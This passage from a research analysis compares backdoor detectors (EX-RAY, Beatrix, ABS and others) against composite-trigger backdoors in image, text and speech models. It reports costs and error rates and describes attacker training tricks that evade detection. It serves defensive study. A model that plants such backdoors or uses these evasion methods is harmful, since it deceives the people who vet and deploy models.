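Liu and colleagues also chose the limit on trigger size according to the attack. They allowed triggers up to half the size of the input for composite backdoors, a quarter for backdoors triggered by reflections, and an eighth for two other kinds. A defender who does not know the type of attack would have to choose one limit or try several. Knowing the type of attack is a weaker assumption than knowing the attacker's mixer, but it may have made the results somewhat better than they would be in practice.

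Liu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for several other detectors, each tested on 20 clean models and 20 with composite backdoors, apparently the same 40 models each time. DeepInspect uses a neural network to generate possible triggers, while NeuronInspect and TABOR use techniques for explaining a model's predictions.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 20) |
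|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 7 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 3 | 1 |
| ABS | 16 | 13 |
| MNTD | 15 | 6 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 19 |
| NeuronInspect | 4 | 0 |
| TABOR | 3 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 14 | 4 |
| K-Arm with EX-RAY | 16 | 6 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 17 | 3 |

DeepInspect caught every backdoored model only because it flagged almost every model. K-Arm, which was not designed for composite attacks, missed 17 of 20 backdoored models on its own but only four when combined with EX-RAY. The samples are too small to rank the better detectors reliably, because a detector that catches 17 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

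### What EX-RAY costs and how an attacker might evade it

On a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, ABS took an average of 337 seconds per TrojAI model and EX-RAY then took 95, for a total of about seven minutes. ABS passed an average of 8.5 triggers per model to EX-RAY, which spent about 12 seconds on each.

These models had 15 to 45 classes, and Liu and colleagues do not give a running time for the face model, which has 1,283. ABS selects only three likely targets for each source class, so it would run 45 to 135 searches on a TrojAI model and 3,849 on the face model. If the searches take equally long and account for all of ABS's running time, the face model would need roughly three to eight hours, plus the time for EX-RAY. Testing each pair three times by sampling would take about three hours on the older card. But the number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of classes, so trigger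 inversion should be faster on much larger models.

Liu and colleagues tried three attacks designed to evade EX-RAY, all on CIFAR-10 and none with a composite trigger. The first used part of a dog picture as the trigger for the class dog, so the planted features were features of the target class. EX-RAY detected all ten models when the trigger covered 80 or 120 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, but only half at 200 pixels. The 200-pixel trigger also worked on 70% of images in clean models, so the attacker gained little by planting the backdoor.

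In the second attack, an extra training term made the internal features of triggered images resemble those of the target class. EX-RAY still detected every backdoored model, but EX-RAY's false-alarm rate rose from zero to 65% as the term became stronger. The model's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 82%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people would be unlikely to use the model.

That conclusion seems too optimistic. Lin and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model was only 82.7% accurate, so a customer with no other model for comparison might accept a model with 82% accuracy. A milder version of the attack kept accuracy at 86% and still caused false alarms on 35% of clean models.

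The third attack used a trigger that looked like one class to the model but had internal features close to those of the target class. EX-RAY detected between 65% and 100% of these models, and it detected fewer when the triggers were larger. It also flagged 10% of clean models.

A composite attacker could also try to make the features of a combined airplane and automobile resemble those of a bird. The original attack probably does this to some extent, because its training loss includes a term that pulls together images with the same label, and the poisonous samples are labeled bird. EX-RAY's 92 detections were therefore probably made despite some hiding of this kind. The results do not show how well EX-RAY would work if an attacker strengthened that loss term.

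### How Beatrix examines individual inputs

Beatrix looks for inputs whose features inside the model do not fit the label the model gives them. If a model labels a picture of a joined airplane and automobile as a bird, the picture may still activate features that pictures of real birds rarely activate. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* measures this mismatch using correlations between features.

A convolutional network stores its features in channels, each of which responds to a certain visual pattern at every position in the picture. Let vᵢₖ be the activation of channel i at position k. The Gram matrix contains, for each pair of channels i and j,

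Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖ vⱼₖ

This value is high when both channels are strongly active in the same places. If one channel responds to wheels and another to car windows, a picture showing part of a car may give a high value, while a picture of a bird normally gives a low one. To give more weight to strong activations, Beatrix also calculates versions in which it raises the activations to a higher power and then takes the corresponding root of the sum. Powers up to four were enough in most of the experiments.

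The defender first runs about 30 clean images per class through the model. For every entry of the matrix, Beatrix records the median and the typical distance from it, and accepts values within ten times that distance of the median. If an entry has a median of 2 and a typical distance of 0.3 for real birds, the accepted range is −1 to 5. A new picture labelled bird with a value of 12 then has a deviation of (12 − 5) / 5 = 1.4 for that entry. Beatrix averages the deviations over all entries and flags the picture if the average exceeds a threshold.

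The defender sets the threshold using clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass. This step needs no triggered examples, so the defender does not have to know the trigger or the mixer. Unlike the sampling defence, Beatrix needs access to the model's internal features.

Beatrix can also look for the target label in a collection of past inputs. For each class, it splits the inputs into those that deviate and those that do not, then measures how different the two groups are. If the difference is far larger for one class than for the others, that class is probably the target.

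### Composite inputs caught by Beatrix

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested Beatrix on one CIFAR-10 model with the airplane-automobile backdoor. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, Beatrix caught 92.11% of the triggered ones. In the offline test, it identified only the bird label as infected.

Ma and colleagues, who developed the horizontal class backdoor, later ran a similar test on handwritten digits. Their model classified a joined 0 and 1 as 2. Beatrix caught 87.3% of triggered inputs, again with a 5% false alarm rate, and identified 2 as the target label. The model was a poor example of the attack because it labelled only 86.1% of ordinary digits correctly. Their model with a horizontal backdoor reached 99.1%, so a customer would probably have rejected the composite model without using a detector.

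Neither test shows how much of the deviation comes from the backdoor and how much from the mixing, because only the triggered pictures consist of two joined halves. A picture made from halves of two different birds might also deviate from ordinary pictures of birds. If Beatrix flagged many such harmless mixtures, part of its success would come from recognising joined pictures. Neither paper reports testing them.

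This matters most when inputs naturally contain several objects. A defender may be willing to reject any CIFAR-10 picture with a seam, but a face-recognition system that rejected most photographs of two people would be less useful.

Beatrix takes about 35 microseconds per input on an Nvidia RTX 3090, so it can run on every picture that reaches the model. The online version can catch the first triggered input, but it cannot detect a backdoor before one arrives. The offline version needs triggered inputs in the collection it examines. A customer therefore cannot use either version to check whether a newly purchased model is safe.

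At this stage, a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 500 of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, and each would need a second check. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but neither paper reports how many composite inputs would then go undetected.

An attacker can also train the model to evade Beatrix. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested this on a different kind of backdoor, whose trigger varies from picture to picture, by adding a training term that pulled the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the term became stronger.

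| Weight of the added term | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

The last model is too inaccurate to be convincing, but the attacker does not need a weight that high. At a weight of 0.5, the model lost about three points of accuracy compared with the weakest setting, and nearly half of the triggered inputs escaped detection at the stricter threshold. A model with a composite backdoor might lose more accuracy at the same weight, because it has to keep recognising airplanes and automobiles by the features that the attacker wants to hide, but the experiment does not test this.

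### Beatrix on text and speech

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also tested a language model, BERT, that classified comments as toxic or harmless. With a 5% false alarm rate, Beatrix caught 89.8% of triggered inputs when the trigger replaced a few letters with similar-looking characters, and 75.2% when the trigger was a generated sentence at the end of the comment. It caught 77.5% for a speech-recognition model with a short noise as the trigger.

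These triggers do not require several independent conditions, so the results provide little evidence about composite backdoors in language models. A better test case would be the model described earlier, which gives slanted answers only when a user both asks about policy and mentions a federal role.

Beatrix compares each input with clean examples that received the same class label. A model that writes long, open-ended answers does not assign class labels, so a defender adapting Beatrix to it would first have to find another way to group inputs.

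### How evasive composite backdoors really are

Lin and colleagues say the composite attack is stealthy because it adds no new dominant feature for a scanner to find. But Ma and colleagues argue that the attack changes only the kind of trigger, and that any picture containing the trigger still activates the backdoor. They conclude that the best existing defences can detect it whatever the trigger looks like. Besides their own test of Beatrix, they cite earlier successes of Beatrix and MOTH.

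The evidence that these backdoors are stealthy comes mainly from scanners that test a model before anyone uses it. Neural Cleanse and ABS could not distinguish Lin and colleagues' main backdoored model from a clean one. MNTD was the best detector without EX-RAY on Liu and colleagues' 40 CIFAR-10 models, classifying 73% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues include several of these scanners among the defences they describe as designed for this general type of backdoor, so their claim is too broad.

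Results from methods that examine features more closely support Ma and colleagues. EX-RAY was about as accurate on composite backdoors (83% to 88%) as on backdoors triggered by reflections (80% to 85%), which suggests that composite backdoors are not unusually hard for it to detect. The comparison for Beatrix is less clear. It caught 92.11% of composite inputs on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.9% for a trigger that slightly warps the picture and 99.99% for reflections, but the reflection test used traffic signs.

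The composite attack therefore evades scanners that look for a small trigger or a single dominant neuron, but not defences in general. Ma and colleagues' test adds little evidence, since it used one model with poor accuracy and a detector that works only on inputs. A customer who must judge a model before using it should give more weight to EX-RAY's results, including its 21 false alarms.

### Comparison with the sampling defence

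The table compares sampling with the two methods that detected composite backdoors fairly well. The compute figures for sampling are the earlier estimates for three probes per pair, while the error figures come from the original version with averaged charts.

| | Sampling class combinations | ABS with EX-RAY | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can run | Before deployment | Before deployment | When inputs arrive, or on stored inputs |
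| Access to the model | Predicted labels | Weights and internal features | Internal features |
| Clean data | A small test set covering every class | About 10 images per class | About 30 images per class |
| Main assumption | The defender's mixtures resemble the attacker's | The trigger fits the size limit and changes features unlike those of the target class | A triggered input is present and has features unlike those of its label |
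| Cost | 135 probes for CIFAR-10; 18 minutes to 3.1 hours for 1,283 faces | About 7 minutes per TrojAI model | About 35 microseconds per input |
| What a detection identifies | Both trigger labels and the target | One source class and the target | The suspicious input, or the target label |
| Composite backdoors caught | 6 of 6 models | 92 of 100 models | 92.11% of inputs to one CIFAR-10 model; 87.3% for one digit model |
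| False alarms | 0 of 4 clean models | 21 of 100 clean models | 5% of clean inputs, set by the threshold |

The last two rows do not provide a ranking, because Beatrix's percentages are of inputs while the others are of models, and neither the EX-RAY nor the Beatrix experiments included the sampling defence. Sampling's perfect score is also weak evidence on its own. A detector with EX-RAY's error rates would classify all ten of the same models correctly about 24% of the time, even without a threshold fitted to them.

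ABS and sampling can be compared directly on three of Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. Sampling detected all three, while ABS detected the two trained without mixed or normal samples but missed the main one. Sampling's advantage is small, and the defender in that test had the full validation set.

Because EX-RAY and sampling rely on different assumptions, a defender could use them together. If EX-RAY finds a suspicious trigger from person A to person C, only A's 1,282 possible partners need testing. Three probes for each would take less than 20 seconds on the older card. If the model repeatedly classified mixtures of A and one partner as C, that would confirm the backdoor and identify the second person in the trigger. If this happened with no partner, EX-RAY may have raised a false alarm, or the defender may have used the wrong mixer.
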